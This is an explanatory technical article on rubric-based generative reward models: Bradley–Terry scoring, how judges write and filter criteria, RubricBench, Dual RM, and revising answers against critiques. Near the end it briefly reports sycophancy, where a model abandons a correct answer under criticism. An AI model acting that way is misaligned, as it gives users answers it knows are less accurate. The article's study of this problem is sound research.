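# Rubric-based generative reward models and test-time scaling for preference alignment: how they work and where they are reliable

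## What reward models do and why some of them write rubrics

A reward model rates a language model's answers so that developers can train the language model to give answers that people prefer. This training requires a rating for every answer the model tries, far more than human raters could supply, so the reward model provides the ratings instead. Most reward models are themselves language models that developers have adapted or instructed to evaluate text. The model being trained to answer users is called the policy or assistant model.

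A short program can grade some tasks without a learned substitute for human judgement, for example by comparing the result of a calculation with the known solution or running code against its tests. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such checkers give a clear pass or fail, but work only where a solution or specification already exists. Most requests to an assistant have neither. A letter of condolence has no single correct answer, and a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out what its reader needed. For tasks such as summarising and writing poetry, the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, fit a reward model to their choices, and train the assistant to earn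 a high reward from that model.

### Turning comparisons into a score

A preference pair consists of two answers to one query and a label marking the answer that people preferred. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the user asks for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B says that common ocean animals include sharks, whales and dolphins. An annotator who wants exactly two names will label A as the better answer, but another might prefer B because it offers more.

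Most scorers get from such labels to numbers by way of a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score s and sets the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 at

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(s1) / (exp(s1) + exp(s2)).

Suppose answer A has a score of 2 and answer B has a score of 1. The formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, so we would expect people to choose A in roughly 73 of 100 comparisons. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result. Lambert shows in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference between two scores matters, so we can't tell from a score of 12 alone how good an answer is.

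To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that turns its last internal state into a single number. They then train the model to minimise −log P, where P is the probability that the formula assigns to the answer people actually chose. In the example, this loss is 0.31 if the annotators chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, and training changes the two scores more in the second case. This produces a discriminative reward model, or scorer, which reads a query and an answer and outputs one number.

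A single score records little about why someone preferred an answer. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's book, reviews the axioms under which a single utility function can represent a person's preferences, and argues that essentially none of them apply to RLHF. Preferences change while people are still labelling, and they depend on context and framing. On complex material they can also be intransitive, so that someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Preferences also have several dimensions, which the scorer has to combine into one. For example, a score of 2 for the answer "Dolphin and shark." doesn't show whether the answer earned it by being brief or by naming exactly two species.

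### Scorers and judges

A generative reward model, or judge, is a language model that writes an assessment, called a critique, from which a simple rule extracts a score or verdict. On the ocean question, the judge that Mahan and colleagues trained wrote that the user had asked for two species and that B named three, and it chose A. The same kind of model without this training credited B with a more comprehensive list. Readers can compare the two critiques to find where they differ.

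Judges and scorers differ in what they output. Reward models also differ in whether they rate answers one by one or pick a winner. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, call the first approach pointwise and the second pairwise. Judges and scorers can both work either way. Their own judge, DeepSeek-GRM, is pointwise.

| | Pointwise: a score for each answer | Pairwise: a choice between answers |
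|---|---|---|
| Scorer | The Bradley–Terry reward model | PairRM, where the sign of one number picks the winner |
| Judge | DeepSeek-GRM, which writes a score from 1 to 10 for each answer | A language model that writes which of two answers is better |

The Bradley–Terry scorer learns from pairs of answers but rates each answer separately, which makes it pointwise. A pointwise model can rate any number of answers, while a pairwise model needs at least two and usually needs an extra procedure to turn its choices into a ranking when there are more than two.

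A scorer computes a fixed function, so the same query and answer always yield the same number. By contrast, a judge composes its critique by drawing each word from a probability distribution, so a second run can bring up a different consideration, or weigh the same one differently, and end in another verdict. Developers can therefore sample many critiques and combine the verdicts, for instance by majority vote. This is one form of test-time scaling, which means using more computation when a model is in use instead of in training. It helps only if differences between critiques affect the verdict. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested a hybrid that writes a critique and then produces a number through a scorer's final layer. Repeated sampling helped it little because the number hardly moved even when the critique changed a great deal.

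Judges take time to write their evaluations, and DeepSeek-GRM's developers acknowledge that they are much less efficient than scorers of the same size, which hinders their use in large training runs. Not every language model makes a good judge, either. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a dataset of human preference labels, reports a failed attempt to train a judge from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The developers then used a related model that reasons at length before it answers.

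### Rubrics and criteria

A criterion is one dimension of evaluation, such as factual accuracy. A rubric is the set of criteria that a judge applies to the answers to a query, with or without weights. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward for an answer y to a query x as a weighted sum over the K criteria of the rubric:

r(x, y) = w1 · s(c1, x, y) + … + wK · s(cK, x, y).

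Here s(c, x, y) is the answer's score on criterion c, and w is the weight of that criterion. For example, a rubric for the ocean question might have two criteria, following the request and giving detail. "Dolphin and shark." scores 1 on the first and 0.2 on the second; the longer answer scores 0 and 0.8. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the short answer wins by 0.76 to 0.24. Swapping the weights makes the longer answer win by 0.56 to 0.44, even though the criterion scores are the same.

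The reward therefore depends heavily on which criteria count and how much. A scorer's weights determine this in a way nobody can read, whereas a judge that writes its rubric first states its criteria explicitly. Shan and Shao give this legibility as one motive for using rubrics, along with control over which qualities earn a reward. But Liu, Xu and colleagues warn that if a rubric omits an important requirement or includes an irrelevant one, the reward can mislead even though the critique reads fluently. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) found an example in the language model Qwen3-8B, which got 57.04% of the items right on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, but only 50.63% when it followed rubrics it had written itself.

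Research groups use different vocabulary, so it helps to check what a paper means by its terms before comparing results. DeepSeek-GRM calls criteria "principles". Shan and Shao also treat a principle as a single dimension, but distinguish a constitution, which applies to every query, from a rubric, which fits a particular one. *DUAL RM* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "rubric" for what most others call a criterion, so one query has many rubrics. In *C2* (2026), a rubric contains an analysis of the user's intent followed by "criteria-rubric pairs", so the word means both the whole and a part of it. *EnGRICH* (2026) departs furthest from ordinary usage, because its rubrics are closer to lists of findings than to marking schemes. Each rubric holds one to five claims about the two answers being compared, and each claim names Response A or Response B and cites evidence that a reader can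 check.

### From prompted judges to trained ones

By about 2022, developers widely used scorers to train assistants on human comparisons. In 2022, Constitutional AI introduced a fixed list of principles, written by people, that a model used to compare answers. This replaced part of the human labelling. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues showed that strong language models could act as judges without special training. Mahan and colleagues report that these models' verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as experts agree with one another.

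Smaller models did less well. Mahan and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to choose between answers from UltraFeedback, a large collection of preference pairs. It was right 52.25% of the time without written reasoning, barely above chance, and 67.75% with it. Training on preference labels raised their judge's accuracy to 73.9%, matching a Bradley–Terry scorer built from the same model. Each judge result used a majority vote over 32 samples, so the judge needed far more computation to match the scorer.

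In 2025, judges began to write the criteria as well. DeepSeek-GRM writes principles for each query and its answers, then a critique that applies them. The practice has since become common enough that a prompt can request it in one line. The judge in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, receives a query, two answers and the instruction to "propose your rubric and decide which response is better".

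Two training methods recur in this work. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on fixed pairs of outputs, making the chosen one more probable relative to the rejected one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model produce several outputs for the same input and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Developers use both methods to train assistants, whose outputs are answers to users, and judges, whose outputs are critiques with verdicts, so "DPO results" or "GRPO results" can refer to either use. Mahan and colleagues used DPO to train a judge, with critiques that led to the right verdict as the chosen outputs, and DeepSeek-GRM's developers used GRPO to train theirs.

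### A verifier for the verifier

Preference labels can show that a judge reached the wrong verdict, but they don't show whether its reasons were sound. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) splits the probability of a judge's output into the probability of the critique and the probability of the verdict given that critique. Training on labels supervises only the second. A judge choosing between two answers will be right about half the time even if its reasons are worthless, and training will then reward those reasons.

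One remedy is a second model that checks the judge. DeepSeek-GRM's developers trained a scorer to recognise when the judge's principles and critique lead to the correct result. But the scorer can also err, and someone has to label data for it or test it. Liang and colleagues call this the "Matryoshka Doll Problem", after Russian nesting dolls. The assistant needs a reward model, the reward model needs a verifier, and the verifier needs another verifier, with each layer requiring more human annotation.

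Their system, Dual RM, pairs a judge with a scorer to avoid the regress. The judge names a criterion and uses it to criticise and revise two answers, and the scorer measures whether the revised answers are better. If they are, the criterion was worth applying, and no further model has to inspect the reasoning. This mostly shifts the problem to the scorer, which itself learned from preference labels. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a weak scorer may supply unreliable signals, and that scorers often fail on material unlike their training data. The GRPO version of their method still uses the human label for each pair.

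### The pipeline from labels to use

Put in order, the work runs through these steps:

1. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers train a scorer on the labels.
2. A judge reads a query with two answers and writes a list of criteria. In Dual RM's training the list has at most ten.
3. The judge applies a criterion to both answers and writes a critique with a verdict.
4. The judge revises each answer separately, following the critique.
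5. The scorer rates the answers before and after revision. The difference is the quality shift, and a formula turns these numbers and the verdict into a meta-reward, a score for the judge's own work that ranks the criteria.
6. For more accuracy at test time, the judge produces more criteria or more critiques, and the system takes a vote or keeps the criterion with the highest meta-reward.
7. Developers train the judge with DPO or GRPO, so that it comes to favour the criteria and critiques that scored well.
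8. Developers train the assistant, with rubric-based judgements as the reward.
9. A judge that has trained on text alone rates answers that involve images, video or audio. Any improvement there counts as cross-modal transfer.

Few systems include every step. DeepSeek-GRM writes criteria, votes and trains its judge, but it has no revision step. Dual RM includes most of the steps, but Liang and colleagues tested it only on reward model benchmarks and did not use it to train an assistant, so the evidence for step 8 has to come from other systems.

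## Writing the rubric: generating, filtering and choosing criteria

A judge can apply its rubric correctly and still pick the wrong answer if the criteria are wrong for the query. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who types "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". Answer A asks for the interest rate, which the user left out. Answer B assumes a rate of 3% and calculates the savings.

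For this query, a language model wrote a rubric that checked whether the calculation was correct under the answer's own assumptions. B passes, and A fails because it contains no calculation. Human annotators wrote three criteria: the answer should point out that key variables such as the rate are missing, should not calculate a figure from guessed values, and should ask the user for the missing information. A meets all three, while B fails at least the last two.

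The human preference was for A because the result depends heavily on the interest rate. A single deposit of 120,000, compounded once a year for 30 years, grows to about 291,000 at 3% but about 519,000 at 5%. It's also unclear from the query whether the user is making a single deposit. Still, some users would rather have an estimate with a stated assumption than a question, so the human rubric also reflects a preference that not all users share.

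### Before or after reading the answers

The annotators for RubricBench wrote their criteria without seeing the answers, so that they couldn't tailor the criteria to an answer they already liked. They could include requirements that a query only implies, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, trained a model that writes a rubric from the query alone. A second model then applies the rubric to the answers. The rubric doesn't depend on the answers, so developers can store it and reuse it for any number of answers to the same query.

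DeepSeek-GRM, Dual RM and *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) show the judge the answers before it writes the criteria. A judge that has read both answers can focus on where they differ and skip criteria that both meet, such as correct arithmetic. But criteria written for one pair may not suit a third answer, and a judge that favors the longer answer can write criteria that justify choosing it.

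### One fixed rubric or one per query

Shan and Shao use probability to distinguish a constitution, which stays the same for every query, from a rubric for one query. The constitution is a prior distribution P(R) over possible criteria, and the rubric for the query x comes from the conditional distribution P(R | x). In the savings example, the prior might contain honesty as a general principle. Given the query, that principle becomes the more specific requirement to ask for the interest rate.

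Most of these systems write one rubric and don't measure how uncertain it is. Shan and Shao also point out that a fixed list of principles works only if those principles suit every query, while writing a new rubric each time works only if the models that write and apply it are both reliable.

Some methods combine the two. CDRRM starts from a fixed list of dimensions, such as instruction following, logical consistency and safety, and a model selects those that matter for the query. CheckEval, a prompting method, starts from general criteria that people curated. When Zhang and colleagues compared five methods of writing rubrics, CheckEval recovered 53.8% of the criteria that human experts had written, and the other four recovered between 26.3% and 47.5%. Zhang and colleagues think CheckEval probably did better because it starts from human-curated criteria, though the methods also differ in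 other ways.

### Hard rules and general qualities

OpenRubrics divides criteria into hard rules, which the query states explicitly, and principles, which are general qualities such as sound reasoning or a consistent tone. Liu and colleagues illustrate this division with a request for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. One answer was a single paragraph, and the other was more detailed but exceeded the limit. Two judges that wrote no rubric preferred the longer answer, and one of them stated that both answers were within the limit. Rubric-RM, the judge trained on OpenRubrics, used three hard rules and five principles. It checked the paragraph limit first and chose the shorter answer.

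Rubrics seem to help most with this kind of explicit requirement. In the same study, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judged pairs of answers first directly and then with rubrics that GPT-4.1-Mini wrote. With the rubrics, its accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5% on the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions, but fell from 89.6% to 79.6% on the ordinary chat questions of RewardBench, an earlier benchmark for reward models. Its average over ten tests rose from 64.9% to 71.3%. Because a second model wrote the rubrics, some of these changes may come from that model's abilities rather than from using a rubric.

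Models also write hard rules that nobody asked for. One RubricBench task is to write Java code that converts every possible SQL query into MongoDB's format. The human rubric required the answer to admit that covering all cases is unrealistic and to define a subset it could handle. The model's rubric required a particular library and programming pattern, so it favoured an answer that falsely claimed to cover everything.

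To see how common this is, Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Haiku grade criteria from 1 to 5 for rigidity and for necessity. It gave the highest rigidity grade to 12.8% of model-written criteria and 7.7% of human-written ones. It gave the lowest necessity grade, meant for irrelevant or invented requirements, to 17.9% of model-written criteria and 10.1% of human-written ones. The difference between the two groups is more trustworthy than either figure, because it is unlikely that one in ten carefully reviewed expert criteria are really irrelevant.

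### How many criteria, and with what weights

Long rubrics contain a lot of repetition. Liu and colleagues, who developed CDRRM, found that most examples in existing rubric data had at least seven criteria. They randomly deleted up to three criteria from the training examples, along with the reasoning attached to them, and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on held-out data, originally 95.65%, never fell by more than 0.42 percentage points. This shows that models can do without some of the criteria in a long list, though several remained after the deletions.

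In RubricBench, Gemini-3-Flash judged more accurately when it received more human criteria, because the extra criteria covered requirements that the first two had left out. It chose the right answer 75.4% of the time with two criteria per query and 85.3% with up to eight, which is the whole rubric for most queries. Sampling more model-written rubrics did not help, because the extra criteria mostly didn't cover missing requirements. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32.

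Repetition also changes the weights, because a criterion that appears twice counts twice in the weighted sum from the previous section. One of the prompts that Zhang and colleagues used includes a sample checklist for a request for five bullet points. One item on the checklist is for exactly five points, and a later one is for fewer or more than five. An answer with six bullet points would lose credit on both items for one mistake.

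Weighting criteria equally causes trouble when one requirement is essential. A RubricBench query called for a screenplay about a real quarterback from the NFL, the American football league. One answer was a screenplay about an invented player. The other named a real player but was not a screenplay and did not place him in the NFL. The judge marked both as failing the NFL requirement, then chose the screenplay because it met four of the five criteria. The rubric was correct but did not identify which criteria were essential. Zhang and colleagues suggest separating hard constraints from soft ones or giving criteria explicit weights.

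RubricBench uses yes-or-no criteria, which are easy to add up but, as Shan and Shao note, coarse. Criteria with several described levels can separate two answers that would both pass a yes-or-no check, but the rubric writer must decide where each level begins.

### What self-written criteria add

Before training DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek tested whether criteria help a judge score answers better. For each test item, GPT-4o wrote criteria and scored the answers with them, four times over. The researchers kept the criteria whose scores agreed with the correct label. They then compared judges given no criteria, judges that wrote their own, and judges given the filtered set. They ran the comparison on the Chat Hard part of RewardBench and the instruction-following part (IFEval) of PPE, another reward-model benchmark.

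| Judge | Criteria | Chat Hard (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Self-written | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | Filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Self-written | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

GPT-4o gained nothing from its own criteria. Gemma-2-27B, a smaller open model, gained 4.9 points on Chat Hard but lost slightly on IFEval. The paper's description of self-written criteria as ones that "barely improve performance" therefore fits three of the four comparisons, while filtering helped in all four.

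However, the filter needed the correct label for each item, which a deployed judge doesn't have, so the filtered rows show roughly what better criteria could achieve rather than how a working system would perform. Even with this help, GPT-4o got more than a fifth of Chat Hard wrong. Gemma's filtered criteria also appear to have been written by GPT-4o, so its gain from 64.0 to 68.0 may be partly due to using a stronger model to write the criteria, as well as to the filter.

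Criteria proved more useful after training. The trained DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9 over four benchmark scores when it wrote criteria first, and a version without that step averaged 67.5. When eight sampled judgements voted on each item, the averages were 70.6 and 68.0. The loss of about two and a half points is modest, but without voting it puts DeepSeek-GRM slightly below a conventional judge built on the same base model, which the same researchers measured at 67.8.

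### Learning criteria from labelled pairs

If filtering by label produces better criteria, developers can do it on training data, where labels are available, and teach a model to write criteria like the ones that survive. OpenRubrics does this in five steps:

1. The developers collect pairs in which one answer is known to be better. From UltraFeedback they take the answers with the highest and lowest scores. For one set of instruction-following queries, programs check which answers meet every constraint. For science and medical queries, two existing scorers rank the answers.
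2. A language model reads the query, both answers and the label. It writes hard rules and principles that a good answer should satisfy and that explain why the preferred answer is better.
3. The same model reads the query, the answers and the new rubric, this time without the label, and chooses an answer.
4. The developers discard the rubric if the choice disagrees with the label.
5. They train one model to write the surviving rubrics from the query alone, and another to judge pairs with them.

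The contrast in the second step matters because a model given only the query can easily write criteria that both answers meet. In the last step the rubric writer no longer gets the answers, so it has to learn which differences are likely for a given kind of query.

OpenRubrics reports that the base model Qwen3-8B averaged 57.7% when simply prompted to write a rubric and judge. Rubric-RM, built from the same model, averaged 70.1%, and assistants trained on its judgements improved too. Because both the rubrics and the judge's training changed, the comparison doesn't show how much the contrast or the filter contributed.

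CDRRM analyzes the answers and writes the rubric in separate steps, a method called "Contrast-then-Synthesis". First, a model assesses each answer on dimensions it has selected. Every assessment must quote a constraint from the query and the relevant passage of the answer, such as the instruction "no python code" and a block of Python. A larger model then reads the two sets of assessments and writes a short rubric that accounts for the difference between them. OpenRubrics goes from answers to criteria in one step, so it can more easily produce criteria unrelated to either answer. CDRRM applies the same kind of label filter at the end.

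CDRRM's rubric writer was trained on only 3,000 examples. With its rubrics, an 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 85.8% over three benchmarks without further training. Fine-tuning the judge on another 3,000 examples raised this to 87.0%, so most of the performance did not depend on training the judge. Unlike OpenRubrics, CDRRM lets the rubric writer see both answers when the system is in use, so it is hard to attribute any advantage over OpenRubrics to the quoted evidence alone.

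### What the label filter misses

The filter compares only verdicts, so it keeps a rubric that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose a model wrote "prefer the answer without numbers" for the savings query. This rubric picks answer A, which agrees with the label, so the filter keeps it. A model trained on it might mark down a correct calculation for a user who did supply the interest rate.

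A useless rubric can also pass the filter. If a judge would choose the labelled answer 70% of the time without a rubric, a rubric too vague to influence it will pass 70% of the time. The filter removes rubrics that lead the judge away from the labelled answer, but passing it doesn't show that a rubric helped. One way to test this would be to compare the judge's verdicts with and without the rubric on new answers to the same query.

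OpenRubrics can use more than two ranked answers per query, so a rubric has to explain several preferences at once, which should make the test stricter. But the judge using the rubric has to get only half of the pairs right, about what guessing would achieve. OpenRubrics then drops the pairs the judge got wrong and keeps the rubric for the others.

The filter also treats the labels as correct. If annotators tended to choose longer answers, a criterion that rewards length will reproduce their labels. For the science and medical queries in OpenRubrics, the labels came from scorers, so the surviving rubrics may reflect those scorers' biases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that bias can remain in their rubrics, particularly where criteria are subjective or depend on culture. CDRRM's quotations help a reader check that a criterion refers to something real, but an accurate quotation may have nothing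 to do with why people preferred the answer.

### Planning and selecting in Dual RM

Liang and colleagues found that a judge tends to reuse the same few criteria when it writes them while evaluating. Dual RM therefore splits the work into two stages. In the planning stage, the judge reads the query and both answers and writes a comprehensive list of criteria that could distinguish them. In the selection stage, it picks the criterion most critical to the user's intent and gives its name and an explanation. It then judges the answers by that criterion. The judge can plan and select in one pass, but separating the tasks lets developers explore a wider range of criteria and train each skill separately.

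Selection matters because a judge does not reliably write its most useful criteria first. Liang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B judge RewardBench pairs by one criterion at a time, in the order it had written them, and accuracy hardly changed from the first criterion to the last. When they ranked the same criteria by meta-reward, the top ones gave much more accurate judgments than the bottom ones.

Choosing one criterion gives it all the weight, which avoids double counting and keeps minor qualities from outweighing an important one. This works well for the savings query, where everything depends on the missing rate, but not for the quarterback query, where an answer can satisfy the requirement the judge selects and fail the other. The published prompts are less strict than the description of the method. The judging prompt specifies the three most critical dimensions, so anyone reproducing Dual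 RM has to decide how many to use.

### How far model-written rubrics fall short

RubricBench measures the gap between the rubrics that models write and those that experts write. Zhang and colleagues assembled 1,147 comparisons from existing benchmarks, covering chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following, and safety. They looked for difficult cases and kept a pair if it met at least one of three conditions:

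- The query combined several explicit or implied requirements.
- The rejected answer looked better on the surface. It was at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, had better formatting, or sounded more confident.
- Judging the pair required attention to the reasoning, because judge models made two or more distinct reasoning errors when they evaluated it.

Two experts independently wrote criteria for each query, and a senior reviewer merged them, keeping only those the experts agreed on. Each rubric has between two and ten yes-or-no criteria, usually four to six. The researchers then tested judges with no rubric, a rubric the judge generated, and the human rubric, keeping the model and the rest of the procedure the same.

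Across seven models, accuracy ranged from 38.8% to 57.3% without a rubric, from 46.7% to 60.4% with self-written rubrics, and from 73.4% to 85.3% with human ones. The accuracy gap between self-written and human rubrics was smallest for Gemini-3-Pro, at 22.1 points, and largest for GPT-5.1, at 28.3. Stronger models did not reliably have a smaller gap. Some judges scored below 50% because the test pairs were selected to favour cases in which the worse answer looks better. For the same reason, the gap could be much smaller on everyday queries.

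The results for Gemini-3-Flash, which used a prompt modelled on OpenRubrics, show how much the gap varies by domain:

| Domain | Share of comparisons (%) | Self-written rubric (%) | Human rubric (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 8.8 | 74.2 | 85.5 | 11.3 |
| Science and mathematics | 23.8 | 65.2 | 84.4 | 19.2 |
| Chat | 36.5 | 54.4 | 82.1 | 27.7 |
| Coding | 23.9 | 59.0 | 88.2 | 29.2 |
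| Safety | 7.0 | 25.3 | 91.3 | 66.0 |

Safety accounts for only about 80 comparisons, but a gap of 66 points is far too large to be sampling error. One of the safety queries asked for fetishistic fiction about a real celebrity. The model's rubric rewarded the sensory detail the user wanted and had no criterion for refusing, so the judge preferred the answer that complied.

The prompt is partly responsible, because it describes the model as a specialist in instruction following and asks for a checklist of whether an answer obeys every directive. That almost rules out a criterion that favours refusal. But other prompting methods also did poorly, with safety scores between 28.8% and 38.8% on Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-v3.2. FARE, a judge trained without explicit rubrics, reached 63.6%. All the rubric methods in the comparison relied on prompting, so we can't tell from these results how well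 the trained rubric writers of OpenRubrics or CDRRM would do.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria with those in the human rubric. For each of the five methods, more than half of the generated criteria had no match, and for three methods the share was above 70%. They call this the "hallucination rate", which is too harsh because the matching was strict and the senior reviewer had removed criteria considered inessential, so a sensible extra requirement would count as a hallucination. The missing criteria are stronger evidence of a problem. Even the method with the longest lists, at about 15 criteria per query, recovered less than half of the experts' criteria.

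A smaller test measured the effects of the rubric and the judge separately. Two human annotators evaluated 100 of the pairs and reached 92% accuracy with human rubrics but only 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini scored 83% and 54%, respectively. Using human judges instead of Gemini raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points, while using human rubrics instead of Gemini's raised it by about 30. The annotators did not judge the pairs without a rubric, so it is unclear whether Gemini's criteria misled them or only failed to help with difficult pairs.

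## Revising answers against a criterion, and whether revision helps

RubricBench relied on experts to identify good criteria. Dual RM instead tests a criterion by having the judge revise both answers to satisfy it.

In the savings example, suppose the criterion is "asks for missing information". The judge comments that answer A includes a question about the interest rate but not about whether the user will make one deposit or several, and that answer B includes no questions. It then revises each answer separately, adding the question about deposits to A and a question about the rate to B. With ten criteria, the judge writes 20 revised answers for each pair.

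The correction prompt that Liang and colleagues published supplies the query, an answer and the judge's comments. It tells the model to follow the comments strictly and not to merge the two answers. Merging would make the scores hard to interpret. If a merged version of A asked for the missing information and also included B's calculation, we couldn't tell which change had raised its score. The two revised answers would also become nearly identical, and one of Dual RM's scoring formulas compares them with each other.

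This instruction may not prevent all borrowing. The prompt refers to two answers but has space for only one, and the comments can still include material from the other. For example, a comment such as "unlike B, this answer gives no figure" could easily lead the model to add one.

### Three uses for a revised answer

Developers can show a revised answer to the user, use it to test whether a critique was helpful, or train another model on it, and the standard for a good revision depends on the use. A revision shown to the user should be better than what another method could produce with the same compute, such as writing several new answers and picking the best. To compare critiques, developers only need to see which one led to the larger improvement, even if the best revision is mediocre. Revisions used as training data should differ from the originals in ways worth learning, because a model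 trained on revisions that are merely longer will learn to write longer answers.

Dual RM uses revision as a test, and Liang and colleagues report how well the resulting scores rank criteria. They don't report whether people would prefer the revised answers, so evidence for that has to come from other systems.

### Changing the criteria but not the writer

In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) kept the writing model fixed and varied the source of the criteria. The model drafted a text for each of the 1,000 open-ended writing tasks in the WritingBench benchmark. The system reviewed each draft against a rubric, and the model revised the draft using the request and the review. This continued until a draft earned 90% of the rubric's points or the model had made four revisions. If no draft reached 90%, the system returned the highest-scoring one. A separate critic model then rated the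 final texts by the benchmark's own criteria.

The table shows these ratings for three writers, along with their direct-answer scores from the paper's main comparison. RubricGen-4B is a small model that Zhao and colleagues trained to write rubrics.

| Source of criteria | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 0.745 | 0.795 | 0.796 |
| Human-curated | 0.803 | 0.824 | 0.838 |
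| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.788 | 0.846 | 0.836 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.809 | 0.855 | 0.849 |
| RubricGen-4B | 0.803 | 0.846 | 0.864 |

Every source of criteria improved the scores. The least helpful source for each writer added 0.029 to 0.043, and the most helpful added 0.060 to 0.068, so any of these rubrics gave around half or more of the largest gain. The best source varied by writer. DeepSeek-R1's criteria helped DeepSeek-V3 less than human criteria did, but helped DeepSeek-V3.1 more. Human criteria worked best for a fourth writer, LongCat-Flash-Chat.

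These results do not establish that RubricGen-4B writes better criteria than people do. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the final ratings, and the study's four human experts evaluated other texts but not these revisions. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, RubricGen-4B's criteria also led to a lower score than human criteria on length requirements, 0.820 against 0.840.

Some of the improvement may also come from selection, because the system could choose among up to five drafts. Zhao and colleagues compared revision with direct answers and with general feedback from a language model, but not with choosing the best of five independent drafts. Most of the improvement occurred within three rounds, counting the first draft.

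### Giving the criteria before the model writes

Developers can avoid the extra drafts by putting the rubric in the prompt from the start. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write this way. The model scored 0.725 on WritingBench when its training examples had no rubrics, 0.719 when they had rubrics that another model had produced in a single step, and 0.816 when they had rubrics built in three stages. To build the three-stage rubrics, a model lists 15 to 20 candidate criteria, merges them into five to eight, and describes what an answer must do to earn each score.

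Rubrics don't automatically help, and how they are written seems to matter a great deal. But the rubrics also determined which example texts the model learned from, so the prompts alone don't explain the difference. Reinforcement learning later raised the score from 0.816 to 0.863. Four experts, who didn't know which model had written each text, gave the finished model 0.708 and the original Qwen3-4B 0.546.

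*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect from giving rubrics to models that had not been trained with rubrics in the prompt. With rubrics from the paper's trained generator, Qwen3-4B earned 27.87% of the available points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by human experts, compared with 26.33% for the baseline. Qwen3-8B earned 44.83%, compared with 43.56% for the baseline.

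These gains are hard to interpret. Ding and colleagues call the 4B baseline "Vanilla" in one table and "Base Model (Direct)" in another, so the baseline may have had no rubric or a rubric from an untrained generator. They also ran each experiment only once. They prompted the model to draft its normal answer first and treat the rubric as an optional check that could be wrong, which may have limited the effect.

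### Revision compared with fresh attempts

In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether revision is a good use of computation. Their benchmark, JETTS, covers mathematics, programming and instruction following. In the revision test, a model wrote an answer and revised it up to nine times using a judge's ratings and critiques, and the judge then picked the best version. They tested six judges.

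Zhou and colleagues compared the revised answers with the model's default answers, generated by choosing the most probable word at each step, and with the judge's pick from ten separately generated answers. They divided the performance after revision by the performance of each alternative and kept the lower ratio. Suppose the default answers are correct 60% of the time, the judge's picks 66%, and the revised answers 63%. The ratios are 1.05 and 0.95, so revision scores 0.95 because it did worse than picking from ten answers, even though it improved on the default.

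The judges' average scores ranged from 0.941 to 0.996. Revision did not clearly beat both alternatives on any dataset, and instruction following suffered most, with losses of up to 10%. *Writer-R1* did not compare revisions with fresh drafts, so these results don't contradict it.

The revisions often changed little. Even for Llama-3.1-8B, which revised far more than the other models, the judge most often chose the original answer as the final one. Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 revisions and repeatedly found critiques that praised a wrong answer because it was easy to follow, or criticised minor points of style in a correct one. The style criticisms sometimes led the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

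JETTS tested models from 2024 or earlier, and its judges were trained to evaluate answers rather than to guide revisions. The results give reason for caution about revising answers based on an ordinary judge's explanations, but they don't show that better critiques would also fail.

### Who revises

Researchers disagree about whether models can correct themselves without outside feedback. Zhou and colleagues cite studies from 2022 onwards in which models improved their own answers, and later studies that found serious limits. Sceptics ask why a model that can recognise its mistake didn't give the right answer in the first place.

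Revision may help because checking an answer can be easier than writing one. For example, a model might exceed a two-paragraph limit while writing, then notice when it counts the paragraphs. Revision seems less likely to help with a faulty proof, because the model may use the same faulty reasoning to check it.

Outside feedback poses a different problem because the model must decide which criticism to accept. *ReCrit* (2026) divides the effect of feedback into corrections, where a wrong answer becomes right, and sycophancy, where a right answer becomes wrong. If a model corrects 15 answers out of 100 and spoils 12, its accuracy rises by only three percentage points. Training that used this distinction raised Qwen3.5-4B's average accuracy after feedback on three benchmarks from 38.15% to 51.49%, compared with 41.71% for the best of four other training methods. Models thus seem able to learn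 to respond well to criticism, at least on questions with known answers.

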